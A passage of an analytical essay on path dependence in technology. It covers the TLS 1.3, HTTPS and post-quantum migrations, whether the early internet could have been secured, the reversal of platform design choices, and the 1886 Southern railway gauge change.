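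The designers of TLS 1.3 then disguised it as TLS 1.2. The old version field in the opening message always gives the number for TLS 1.2, and the real version number is in a later part that old equipment ignores. The two ends also exchange a few meaningless messages to make the start of a connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. By the third quarter of 2026, TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer protocol that incorporates it, accounted for 93.9% of web traffic in the Cloudflare data that TechnologyChecker reports.

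QUIC replaces TCP for web traffic, which is the change Handley thought would take a decade or more. Google began testing it in 2013 between its own browser and its own servers, so it could start without anyone else's agreement. Its engineers put QUIC inside UDP, a very simple protocol from 1980 that most middleboxes already let through, because middleboxes would have discarded a new packet type. They also encrypted nearly everything in the packet, including the counters that middleboxes read in TCP. Middleboxes cannot depend on details they cannot see, so the designers remain free to change them. Where a network blocks UDP, the browser goes back to TCP.

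The IETF made QUIC a standard in 2021. About 20% of requests to Cloudflare now use HTTP/3, the version of the web's protocol that runs on QUIC, down from 23% a year ago. Handley's forecast that such a change would take at least a decade was about right, even for a company that controlled both ends of the connection.

Encryption makes it harder for network operators to trace faults or filter traffic, because they cannot read the packets. Some of the broken middleboxes were doing jobs that a school or employer wanted done.

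Chrome also sends some random, meaningless values in its TLS messages. Servers are supposed to ignore values they do not know, and one that does not will fail at once, while its makers can still fix it. Collingridge recommended decisions that stay easy to correct, and sending these values is a low-effort way to keep a protocol correctable after billions of people have started using it.

### The web's move to HTTPS

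Websites switched to encrypted connections much faster than networks switched to IPv6. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in the mid-1990s, but for almost twenty years few sites outside banking and shopping used it on every page. At the end of 2015, about 40% of pages loaded in Firefox used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. By early 2020, the figure was about 80%. Cloudflare now reports that 95% of requests use HTTPS.

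HTTPS spread because it became cheaper and easier to adopt, and because sites gained more from it. The web's size cannot have been what held it back, since the web was far larger in 2015 than in 1995. A site needs a certificate, a digital document that proves its identity to browsers, and for years getting one took money and effort. Cloudflare began to supply free certificates to its customers in 2014 (Cloudflare, 2026), and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, offered them to everyone from late 2015. Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance had given engineers a reason to want these changes.

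Every common browser already supported HTTPS, so a site could switch on its own and protect its visitors the same day. The table compares the changes so far.

| Change | Who had to move | What an early mover gained | Did it work with the old system? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP to TCP/IP | About 400 computers with one funder | Little, but the funder cut off those who stayed | Only through relays | About 18 months |
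| Classless addresses | Network operators, mostly using one maker's routers | Blocks of the right size | Yes | About two years for the main networks |
| IPv4 to IPv6 | Tens of thousands of networks, and the sites they reach | At first nothing, later savings on NAT | No | About half of users after 27 years |
| TLS 1.2 to 1.3 | A few browser makers, and server operators | Faster and safer connections | Yes, once disguised | Over 90% of traffic within eight years |
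| HTTP to HTTPS | Hundreds of millions of sites, each alone | Protected visitors, better ranking, no warning label | Yes | 40% to 80% in about four years |

How hard a protocol is to change depends more on how many others must switch before an adopter benefits than on how many must switch in total. Far more sites had to adopt HTTPS than networks had to adopt IPv6, but each site could benefit without waiting for others because browser makers had added support years before. Networks that adopted IPv6 did not benefit until the owners of a large part of the world's traffic adopted it too. The difference comes mostly from compatibility, because a design that works with the old one benefits early adopters immediately. Without compatibility, someone needs the power to turn the old system off, as ARPA had in 1983.

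Handley's rule is that companies change the core of the network out of "fear or greed", and more often out of fear. A change that helps every network equally gives none of them an advantage over competitors, so companies put it off until something is about to break. The fear can also come from a powerful company, as it did with HTTPS. Google chose the date when Chrome would start showing a warning label on sites without HTTPS, and those sites risked losing visitors.

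### Replacing public-key encryption

The current test is the replacement of public-key encryption, the part of TLS that lets two computers with no earlier contact communicate securely. It handles key agreement, in which the browser and the website settle on a secret key that an eavesdropper cannot work out, and authentication, in which the website uses its certificate to prove its identity. Both have relied on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them, though nobody is known to have built one that large. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024.

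Key agreement has changed quickly. Cloudflare made post-quantum key agreement available for all its sites in 2022, but it works only when the visitor's browser also supports it. The table gives the share of human traffic to Cloudflare that used it.

| Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 29% | InfoQ (2025) |
| December 2025 | 52% | SiliconANGLE |
| April 2026 | Over 65% | Cloudflare |
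| December 2026 | 73% | GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) |

A few companies caused most of this rise. SiliconANGLE describes immediate surges in some regions after Apple turned the feature on by default in an iPhone update. Early adopters also benefit immediately, because spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when they have a better computer, and the new method protects connections against this. It runs alongside the old method, so an attacker has to break both, and a browser that connects to an old server uses the old method alone.

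Even so, some middleboxes and old servers failed when Chrome turned the feature on by default in 2024. The new keys add more than 1,100 bytes to the browser's opening message, which then no longer fits in a single packet of about 1,500 bytes. The makers of the equipment that failed had assumed that the message would always arrive in one piece.

Authentication has barely started. GeekRadar reports that even the protected 73% of connections still use old certificates. Size is one obstacle. A typical connection involves about five digital signatures and two public keys. With a common current method these take up 64 bytes each, and with the smallest version of NIST's main new signature standard they take up 2,420 and 1,312:

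- current: 5 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 448 bytes
- new: 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

Cloudflare is working on a new kind of certificate and aims to be ready to issue it by the end of March 2027.

The larger obstacle is that new certificates protect nobody while browsers still accept old ones. An attacker who could forge an old certificate would present the forgery, even if the real site had switched to a new one. A site that dropped its old certificate early would lose visitors whose browsers could not read the new one, and a browser that refused old certificates early could not open most websites. The benefit therefore comes only when the old method stops working, much as in 1983 but with billions of devices. Unlike with IPv6, sites can offer both kinds of certificate in the meantime, and three or four browser makers can set the cut-off date.

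They and other large companies have brought their dates forward. In spring 2026 Google set 2029 as its target for the whole switch and prioritized authentication, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Fast-Tracks Plans to Defeat Q-Day Threat*. Cloudflare adopted the same target in April. A US executive order set a deadline of 2030.

Pressure to move to post-quantum cryptography rose in the first week of December. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to move as soon as possible. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon supported the call but did not agree on a date. The next day Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

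Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the urgency in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to quantum computers. The companies told the government and are withholding the details, but they say that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. Both had expected to spend several more years switching their own systems, but they now plan to finish by the middle of 2027, and sooner for the most critical ones.

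The flaws were in the mathematics from the start, but nobody choosing these methods decades ago could have been expected to know. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence, and Collingridge warned about the same situation. The shortage of IPv4 addresses is a different case because engineers predicted it.

The response so far partly supports the view that late correction works. Cloudflare took two years off its deadline within eight months, although the amount of work had not shrunk, so some of the original schedule must have reflected priorities more than difficulty. But the companies could hurry only because a replacement was ready. NIST had spent eight years choosing and testing the new methods, and Cloudflare had been preparing since 2019, all before anyone could prove that the new methods were needed. If the weaknesses had come to light in 2016, equally worried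 companies would have had no replacement ready to deploy.

These dates are promises that cover only the companies' own systems. Other systems may take longer. Cloudflare describes encrypted links between a company's locations as years behind the web, because they rely on specialised hardware and equipment from different makers has to work together. The same is likely to be true of payment terminals, factory controllers and hospital machines, which no browser maker can update overnight and whose owners may not know what encryption they use.

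## Could the internet have been made secure at the start?

Around 1980, the network that became the internet had a few hundred computers and one funder, ARPA, which could cut off anyone who refused a change. If anyone could have built security into the network's foundations, it was ARPA. Bommasani and colleagues believe that researchers had identified the weaknesses by then and that policymakers missed the opportunity.

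Mueller argues in the Internet Governance Project review that "there was no such opportunity" to make the internet secure at the start, because nobody in 1975 knew what an open, global network would need.

Both sides get dates wrong. Bommasani and colleagues write that researchers had found the weaknesses "decades earlier" than the Morris worm of 1988. As Mueller points out, two decades earlier was 1968, before research on the internet had begun. But Mueller is wrong to dismiss 1975 as too early on the grounds that the Internet Protocol was defined only six years later. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn had worked out the basic design in 1973 and published it in May 1974, and it was still open to change in 1975.

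### The crimes of 1974

The earliest evidence in the California report is the 1976 survey, which reported 339 computer crimes. Its author, Theodore Linden, worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the US standards agency, which published the survey as a technical note. Most of the crimes were simple frauds by employees. A clerk might feed false data into a payments system so that cheques went to a dummy company. Linden got the figures from conversations with one man, who could not publish the details.

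Bommasani and colleagues put these crimes next to Linden's complaint about disorganised operating systems, as if the disorganisation explained the crimes. But Linden wrote that the frauds had not exploited weaknesses in operating systems, though a skilled programmer could do so in future.

The survey is better evidence that people knew how to build safer computers. Linden recommended running each part of a program in a "small protection domain", where it could reach only what it needed for its current task. Cerf (2019) recalls that MIT's Project MAC had built hardware with eight levels of privilege for a similar purpose in the 1960s. But Linden warned that many of his colleagues disagreed, and his method for making small domains efficient depended on a different way of addressing memory. The National Bureau of Standards (1976) complained in a second report that the same flaws kept reappearing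 in different systems, and concluded that the manufacturers could usually fix them most efficiently.

Mueller asks sarcastically whether the government should therefore have regulated computer makers. In 1983, the Defense Department took the milder step of publishing criteria for rating the security of the systems it bought. Makers of ordinary computers mostly aimed for the lower ratings.

### What the designers wanted

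David Clark, who led the technical development of the internet's protocols for most of the 1980s, set out their purposes in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988). The main aim was to connect existing networks. Clark then listed seven further goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or the machines linking them fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
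3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Connecting a computer takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources used.

Clark wrote that ordering the design goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. Survival came first because the network was for military use, and accounting for resources came last because an army at war worries less about it. A commercial network would have reversed the two.

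Security is not among the goals listed in David Clark's 1988 paper, "The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols". In a commentary he added in 2013, Clark called this "somewhat odd" and could not reconstruct why it had been left out. Even the paper's discussion of failures does not suggest that an enemy might cause them. When Clark drew up requirements for a new internet in about 2008, he put security first.

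Forgetfulness only partly explains why security was omitted, since some of the design goals work against it. A network that any organisation can join easily has few ways to keep out a careless or hostile one. The design also relied on the connected computers to keep track of each conversation, which in Clark's words placed "rather more trust" in them than other designs did.

### Encrypted networks in the 1970s

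The Defense Department did think about encryption, but mainly for its own secrets. In Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, Whitfield Diffie, who later co-invented public-key encryption, describes a 1972 meeting. Larry Roberts, who was funding the ARPANET, proposed joint work on security to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Roberts's office would not pay for classified research, and the NSA's research director did not want to do unclassified research.

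Classified work on encryption went ahead. The historian Bradley Fidler says in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that design of an encryption system for a parallel defence network began in 1973, and that the system was operating by 1976. Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2* summarises research by DuPont and Fidler on one such encryption device, the Private Line Interface, which sat between a computer and the ARPANET's switches. The switches could carry encrypted data without modification, and DuPont and Fidler argue that this set the pattern of adding encryption at the edge of a network. HTTPS follows the same pattern today.

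From about 1975, Cerf worked with the NSA on encrypting internet packets. Existing equipment scrambled a continuous stream, but packets can arrive out of order, so each one needed a marker showing which part of the key to use. The project then built an encryption device around the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government published in 1977. A participant in *Question*, a thread on an internet history mailing list, recalls secure connections working over TCP a few years before the 1983 switch.

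Researchers also published their work openly. Stephen Kent's 1976 thesis, *Encryption-Based Protection Protocols for Interactive User-Computer Communication*, presented a complete set of protocols for protecting the link between a computer and its users. The protocols hid the contents of messages, detected tampering, and let each end check the other's identity. ARPA paid for part of the research.

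So encryption was feasible, at least among people who already had some connection with each other. An open network was harder because of the keys. With a cipher like DES, both ends need the same secret key, and someone has to deliver it safely. If every pair of computers had its own key, the network would have needed:

- 1983, about 400 computers: 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 keys
- 1988, about 60,000 computers: 60,000 × 59,999 ÷ 2 = 1.8 billion keys

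A central office could have handed out keys on request, but every network would have had to trust it. Its failure would also have stopped all new connections, which conflicts with the first goal on Clark's list. Cerf calls delivering keys in the 1970s project "a nightmare".

Public-key encryption, which Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, removed the need to deliver secret keys by hand. Cerf recognised its importance but left it out of the network. He told the South China Morning Post (*The internet was born with two major flaws*) that after five years' work he wanted to get the network built and tested, and that stopping to add encryption would not have helped. He also doubted that the graduate students doing most of the work would look after their keys, and thought the extra difficulty might have put people off the network. He believed engineers could add encryption later.

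Cerf gave these explanations decades afterwards, and they are not entirely consistent. In the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *How the 'Internet Evangelist' Spreads the Word*, he said he would have liked to introduce public-key encryption sooner. But there were practical obstacles. According to the same mailing list thread, one early version of TCP had to swap between a small program and a large one because the university computer running it had so little memory. The federal standard called for DES in special hardware, which each site would have had to buy.

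Secrecy was also an obstacle. Cerf told Scientific American that in 1973 the only encryption technology he could get was classified. His secured version of the internet was classified too, so he could not tell his colleagues about it. According to Gizmodo's *The NSA Hated Civilian Encrypted Data*, the NSA tried to block publication of academic and commercial research on encryption and gained influence over the length of DES keys. The ARPANET had reached Norway and Britain in 1973, and export controls would have kept a protocol that required encryption from spreading freely to foreign universities.

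The government therefore had the expertise to help secure a civilian network in the 1970s, but it had a strong interest in keeping that expertise to itself. Early public intervention would probably have come from the NSA and might not have produced strong security for everyone. Diffie thinks it was "incredibly lucky" that the designers could not build a secure network, because a network that could keep people out would have kept out start-up companies.

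### What the Morris worm exploited

The Morris worm, the California report's main example of a harm that early action could have prevented, spread on 2 November 1988 through computers running versions of the Unix operating system. It got in by three main routes:

- **A program that answered queries about users.** It did not check the length of a request. The worm sent one too long for the space set aside, which overwrote nearby memory and made the computer run the worm's instructions.
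- **A mail program.** Many sites had left on a testing feature that let a remote sender include commands.
- **Passwords.** The worm guessed weak ones, then used them to log in to other computers where the same person had an account. Some computers also accepted logins from machines they listed as trusted.

Morris had programmed each copy of the worm to check whether the computer already had one, but to stay one time in seven even if it did, in case an administrator was faking the answer. Copies piled up until the computers stalled. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers comes from a guess that the worm reached a tenth of the 60,000 or so then connected.

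Encrypting the network's traffic would not have stopped the Morris worm. The infected computers were legitimate members of the network and would have had valid keys, so the worm would have travelled in encrypted packets that were harder to inspect. Checking the identity of each computer might have helped investigators trace the source, but Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT, which would have passed the check.

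Cerf says that buggy software underlies many security problems and that people spread malicious programs on diskettes before they had networks. He has a reason to defend the network he designed, but the worm is evidence for his view. Linden's small protection domains would have been a better defence, since a program that looks up users doesn't need to start other programs.

Another of Bommasani and colleagues' examples, the theft of security clearance records from the US government's personnel office, has the same problem. The theft came to light in 2015 and exposed the data of about 22 million people. The intruders logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials. A second login check, such as a physical key, would have helped more than a different internet protocol.

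Programmers published repairs for the worm's entry points within days, and within weeks the Defense Department's research agency had set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to later attacks. But attackers went on using overlong input to break into other programs for decades, although a 1972 study for the US Air Force had described the technique. Programs written in C, the main language of Unix, do not check the length of input unless the programmer adds a check. C is a more plausible case of lock-in than the network protocol, because replacing it means rewriting an enormous amount of working software.

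### Email without a check on the sender

Two gaps in the internet's own rules did last. One is in SMTP, the protocol that mail servers have used since 1982. The sending computer states who a message is from, and the receiving computer originally had no way to check. In April 1989 Steven Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Labs, included faked email in a published survey of security problems in the internet's protocols.

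Engineers later added three checks, each based on records that a domain name's owner publishes in the internet's public directory of names. Suppose a criminal who owns scam.example sends a message that appears to come from alerts@bank.example.

| Check | What the receiving server compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (2006) | The sending computer with the list of computers that scam.example, the hidden return address, allows to send its mail | Pass |
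| DKIM (2007) | The message's digital signature with the public key that scam.example publishes | Pass |
| DMARC (2012) | The domain that passed, scam.example, with the visible sender, bank.example | Fail |

SPF and DKIM alone would not protect the bank's customers, because a criminal's message can pass both checks using the criminal's own domain. DMARC ties the checks to the domain that the reader sees in the From address. The bank also publishes a policy telling receiving mail servers whether to deliver messages that fail, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

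The checks spread slowly because senders and receivers each gained little by adopting them alone. A bank's records protected its customers only if receiving servers consulted them, and a server that rejected all mail it could not check would have lost many genuine messages. Strict policies also blocked legitimate mail. In April 2014 Yahoo asked receivers to reject any message in its name that failed the checks, and mail that its users sent through discussion lists began to bounce, because the lists altered messages and sent them on from other computers.

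Large mail providers eventually forced the change. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three checks. Google defined bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. It reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users that year. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer mail services in May 2025.

The repair is still partial. The 2024 rules let senders choose the weakest DMARC instruction, which is to deliver messages that fail the check. In 2025 the email security company EasyDMARC found that nearly half of 1.8 million widely used domains had a DMARC record, up from about a quarter in 2023, but fewer than one in ten had it set to reject messages that fail. None of the checks stops a criminal from registering a similar name, such as bank-alerts.example, or breaking into a genuine account.

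### Routing without a check on the announcer

The other gap concerns the routes that data takes. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcements on. The protocol for this, BGP, dates from June 1989 and included no check that a network had a right to the addresses it announced.

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a range of 256 YouTube addresses as its own, intending to discard its customers' traffic to YouTube. Its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing a range of 1,024 addresses that included those 256, but routers follow the narrower announcement, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

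Trust between networks was already a concern in 1988, when Clark described a routing system that let separately run organisations exchange information "even though they do not completely trust each other". He complained that operators had to set policies by hand, which led to errors. In 2013 he wrote that the internet had still not really moved beyond that stage, and that he did not know whether to blame poor design or the difficulty of the task.

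In 2000 Kent and colleagues published a thorough remedy, in which every network along a route would sign the announcement. It required much more of routers and was of little use until most networks joined, and operators did not adopt it. RPKI, which the regional address registries began to offer in 2011, does less. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the statement. If the Hong Kong provider had been able to check announcements this way in 2008, it could have stopped the false route by itself.

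In May 2024, RPKI statements covered more than half of IPv4 routes for the first time, and most of the largest carriers now reject routes that conflict with them. RPKI checks only the network at the start of a route, so an attacker can still pretend to be a neighbour of that network.

### Known dangers, workable remedies and their cost

Whether the internet's builders missed a chance to make it secure depends on whether they knew of the danger, whether they had a practical remedy, and whether that remedy would have slowed the network's growth or stopped it. The answers differ from one weakness to the next.

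| Weakness | Was the danger known? | Was a remedy practical? | Would it have slowed growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted traffic | Yes, by 1972 | By 1976 for closed groups, but not for strangers until the 1990s | Probably a lot |
| Software that attackers can take over | Yes, by 1972 | Partly, with redesigned operating systems | It would have made computers dearer |
| Forged email senders | Yes, by 1989 | Yes, from about 1987 | Probably little |
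| False routes | Yes, by 1989 | Yes, on the main American network until 1995 | Apparently not |

The dates for email and routing are the most damaging to Mueller's position. SPF needs only a published list, not encryption, and the directory of names could hold free text by 1987. Much email then passed through relays between networks and would have failed an SPF check, but introducing the check would not have required any new science.

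A check on routing already existed. The National Science Foundation's network, the backbone of the American internet from the late 1980s, kept a database of which regional network could announce which addresses, and its routers ignored other announcements. The foundation retired the backbone in 1995. The commercial networks that replaced it could decide for themselves whether to check announcements, and many did not. Like Facebook's more private early defaults, this safeguard disappeared as the system grew.

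Mueller could reply that these two gaps stand out only in hindsight. Bellovin described about a dozen problems in 1989, and some turned out to matter much less than others. This is a fair objection to an expensive remedy for any one problem, but a weaker objection to cheap checks, because the network's funders could have paid for several and accepted that some would prove unnecessary.

Mueller is right, however, to reject the larger claim that someone could have secured the whole internet in the 1970s. Cerf says that even proposing today's longer addresses for what was then an experiment "would have been laughable". Compulsory encryption would have been a far heavier burden, and engineers later managed to add it. The California report's history still holds up on narrower points. The builders left out checks that would have been easy to add while one funder could require them, and the repairs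 then took decades because thousands of independent networks and mail operators had to cooperate. The best opportunity to add those checks came between about 1987 and 1995, mostly after the Morris worm.

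## Which choices lasted, which were reversed, and how long it took

Nearly every early choice in the four histories has changed, but usually only for some people. The table compares thirteen of these choices. "Partly reversed" again means that a change reaches only some people or that users must look for it. For those choices, the years are counted up to the first change that affected a large group.

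| Early choice | Set in | State in late 2026 | Years to change | Main force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook shows the newest posts first | 2006 | Reversed | 3 | Owner |
| Facebook hides profiles from outsiders | 2005 | Reversed | 4 | Owner |
| TikTok picks videos from a profile of the user | 2017 | Partly reversed (option in the EU, minors in California) | 6 | Law |
| Browsers accept third-party cookies | 1994 | Partly reversed (Safari, Firefox) | 9 | Rival |
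| Internet addresses come in three block sizes | 1981 | Reversed | 12 | Joint action |
| Apple takes 30% of app sales | 2008 | Partly reversed (small developers, some countries) | 13 | Owner |
| Apple bans links to cheaper prices | 2011 | Partly reversed (US, EU, Japan, Brazil) | 13 | Court |
| Apple runs the only iPhone store | 2008 | Partly reversed (EU, Japan, Brazil) | 16 | Law |
| Android installs apps from any developer | 2008 | Partly reversed (participating stores in four countries) | 18 | Owner |
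| Apple reviews every iPhone app | 2008 | Lasted | 18 so far | None |
| Internet addresses have 32 binary digits | 1981 | Partly reversed (up to half of users) | 31 | Joint action |
| A public directory names domain owners | 1982 | Reversed | 36 | Law |
| Mail servers accept any claimed sender | 1982 | Partly reversed (bulk mail to large providers) | 42 | Joint action |

A reversal is not always a repair. Both of Facebook's reversals removed a design that its critics would now like to have back.

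### Age

If commitments harden with time, old choices should change less often than young ones. The three slowest changes in the table do concern choices from the early 1980s, but this is partly arithmetic, since a choice made in 2008 cannot have taken 31 years to change by 2026. A fairer measure adds up the years that the choices stood before their first change and asks how often a change came. In the first decade, nine choices stood for the full ten years and the other four for 3, 4, 6 and 9, which makes 112 years in all:

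- first ten years: 4 changes in 112 years = 3.6% a year
- after ten years: 8 changes in 109 years = 7.3% a year

For complete reversals alone, the rates are 1.7% and 1.3%. Thirteen cases are too few to show that change becomes more likely with age, but they give no sign that it stops. The domain directory fits the age explanation worst, because it changed after 36 years.

The calendar year seems to matter more than a choice's age. At the end of 2020, seven of the thirteen choices were still intact. Six of those have since changed, at ages between 6 and 42 years, four of them after a law or a lawsuit. The same table drawn up in 2020 would have supported lock-in much better.

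### One owner or many

Of the eight choices that are each controlled by a single company, two count as reversed, five as partly reversed and one as lasting. Of the five that no single company controls, two count as reversed and three as partly reversed. Knowing whether a single company controls a choice therefore helps little in predicting whether it will change.

Having a single owner mainly helps explain how fast a change goes through once somebody has decided on it. MacRumors' *AltStore Available in Japan One Day After Apple Enables Alternative App Marketplaces* (2025) reports that AltStore PAL launched within hours of Apple opening the iPhone to rival stores in Japan in December 2025, although its developer had received no advance notice of the new rules. But Apple's store is also the strongest counterexample to the idea that one owner makes change easy, because it took 16 years and an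 act of the European Union for Apple to allow rival stores. The internet's fixed address blocks are the strongest counterexample in the other direction, because nobody owned the addressing system, yet its operators replaced the blocks in less time than it took for any of Apple's store rules to be relaxed.

### The owner's revenue

Revenue explains more of the table. Facebook changed its feed and its profiles without outside pressure, and both changes served its business. Laws or courts forced the three changes that threatened an owner's income most directly: an alternative to TikTok's feed, links to cheaper prices, and rival iPhone stores. Apple's lower commission falls in between, because the company offered it while Epic was suing but gave up little income.

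Android fits the revenue explanation worst. Google earned no commission on apps from outside its store, yet it allowed them for 18 years, probably because few people used them and blocking them would have gained Google little. App review can't test the explanation, because it protects both Apple's revenue and its customers. Revenue also can't explain much about internet addresses or email, since hardly anyone profits from leaving them as they are.

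The agreement between revenue and outcome is also weaker than it looks, because the judgements about what forced each change and who gained come from the same histories. A change in payoff with a known date would be a better test. The domain directory provides one, since 15 years of argument about it ended in the same month that European fines took effect.

### The number of parties who must move together

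The internet's 32-bit addresses and email without sender verification are still only partly replaced after more than four decades. Replacing either one required thousands of independent operators to act before any of them gained much, and this is the best explanation for why both have lasted.

The domain directory again fits the pattern worst, because shared contracts and a single law let thousands of companies change together. The web's switch to encryption, which is not in the table, is another exception, because each site benefited from switching even if others did not.

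### How the count changes

Of the 13 choices, four have been fully reversed, eight have been partly reversed, and one has not been reversed. Whether this record supports lock-in depends heavily on how the partial reversals are counted, so people on both sides of the debate can cite it.

A different measure would change the result for individual rows. For example, Apple's 30% rate has nearly disappeared when measured by number of developers, because almost all qualify for the lower rate, but it is nearly intact when measured by revenue.

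Apple still makes the App Store the iPhone's only store by default, but some users can now add others. An iPhone owner in Paris who does nothing still has only the App Store. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* explains that a user must be physically in Brazil, Japan or the EU, with an account registered there, to install another store. Only users in the EU can also get iPad apps from other stores and download apps from a developer's website. Sources differ on which countries allow other stores. The Next Web's *Apple opens iOS to rival app stores in Brazil* includes South Korea, whose law covers payments but not stores.

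An option can also create switching costs. Since October, developers in the EU who choose a combination of payment methods have had to keep it for 12 months, according to Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*.

The dates are also a matter of judgement. Apple used to forbid developers to email their users about ways to pay outside the app, but in a 2021 settlement it agreed to allow such emails to users who had consented to them (Fortune, 2021). If this concession counts as the first break in the ban on steering customers elsewhere, the ban held for 10 years rather than 13.

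Some of the outcomes are still provisional. Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute* gives a timetable under which changes to Google's 30% commission reach the last countries in September 2027, so a commission that would have been listed as lasting in 2020 may be listed as reversed in 2028. A reversal could also lose much of its effect. Indie Tooling expects the Supreme Court to rule on Apple's links by the middle of 2027. If Apple wins and brings back a fee close to the old one, the link ban would still count as partly reversed, but few developers would have a reason to use the links.

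### What is missing from the sample

All thirteen choices are well known, mostly because people fought over them. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the study is supposed to explain. Designs that a company quietly dropped in its first year leave little trace, and so do designs that last without bothering anyone, such as the @ sign, which has separated the user from the computer in email addresses since 1971. Adding more cases like the @ sign would raise the share of choices that lasted but would not support the case for lock-in, because nobody is worse off.

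The table also leaves out failed platforms. Friendster and MySpace made early choices about profiles and pages, and their users escaped those choices by moving to Facebook. A rival is the main force in only one row, partly because every platform in the table survived its rivals. Including failed platforms would probably make competition look more powerful.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if platforms had made different choices. If Facebook had kept showing the newest posts first, it might have become a healthier network, or it might have lost its users to a company that ranked posts. The closest substitute is to study partial reversals. Apple, for example, now applies its old and new rules in different countries at the same time. The comparison is imperfect because Apple sets many of the terms under which the alternatives operate.

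Almost any choice that lasts can be called locked in if there is no account of what might have happened otherwise. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David even applied the idea to his opponents, suggesting that economists resist historical explanations because they have already invested in other ways of thinking. He may be right, but economists who simply found his evidence unconvincing would resist them too.

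### The railway gauge change of 1886

Early American railways can show whether the pattern holds outside computing. They were local, and each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, the distance between the rails. Few expected the lines to form a national network. By the early 1880s most of the country used a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but most Southern lines used 5 feet. Where the two gauges met, workers had to lift each car with a steam hoist and swap its wheels.

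In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, Gross (2019) explains why a Southern railway had little reason to convert to the North's gauge alone. Suppose two railways lie end to end, running south from the border. Each year 10,000 tons of freight go from the North to a town on the first line, and 30,000 tons go on to a city at the end of the second. Swapping wheels costs $1 a ton wherever the gauge changes.

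| Who converts | Yearly cost of swapping wheels |
|---|---|
| Neither | $40,000 |
| First railway only | $30,000 |
| Second railway only | $70,000 |
| Both | nothing |

If only the first railway converts, the city's freight still has to stop because the change of gauge moves down the line, and if only the second converts, the freight has to stop twice. If converting costs each railway the equivalent of $12,000 a year, the first would lose $2,000 a year by converting alone, but together they would spend $24,000 a year and save $40,000.

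The railways that solved this problem already belonged to a cartel. Railways and steamship lines had formed the Southern Railway & Steamship Association in 1875, after a series of price wars, to fix prices and share traffic. Its member railways agreed in July 1885 to convert their track, and settled the details the following February. On 31 May and 1 June 1886 they stopped their trains while teams of workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887. The work cost at least $1.2 million, about $31 million in today's money.

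Gross used the cartel's records to follow freight on 52 routes from Northern ports to Southern towns, comparing the railways with steamships, which had always avoided the change of gauge. The railways' share of the traffic rose from 40% to 56% on the shorter routes. It did not rise on the longest routes, where swapping wheels had been a small part of the cost. Total shipments grew no faster on the routes that benefited most.

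Prices did not fall either. On the 36 routes for which Gross found price lists, the few changes in the following year were small increases. Investors expected the railways to keep the gains. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the largest Southern railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than the movement of other railway shares predicted.

Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible but limited its benefits to customers. It gave the companies a place to agree on a date, and its fixed prices let them recover the cost. Competing railways would have had to pass the savings on to customers, leaving nothing to pay for the work. This last claim comes from a model, but railways in other regions had converted without this cartel, and two large lines into the South did so on their own in 1881 and 1885. Gross accepts that the rest might have followed eventually,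 though perhaps later and more slowly. The study ends in 1890, so it would not show growth in trade that took longer to appear.

The gauge change fits the pattern in the table fairly well. The 5-foot gauge dated from the 1830s but was still replaced. The railways had to switch together, which delayed the change until an organisation could set a date, much as ARPA did for its network in 1983. Revenue also mattered, because the companies that paid for the change expected to profit from it. But the gauge change is another famous case that people remember because it worked.

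It also shows that whether an early choice lasted depends on which choice one examines. Southern railways replaced their early gauge in two days, but the country as a whole settled on another early gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, which is still the standard. Gross reports that experts tend to prefer a wider gauge for speed, stability and carrying capacity, so Southern railways may have given up the better gauge for the one that everybody else used. The cartel had dissolved by 1897, after the Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed agreements in restraint of trade.

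## What the histories do to timing arguments about AI

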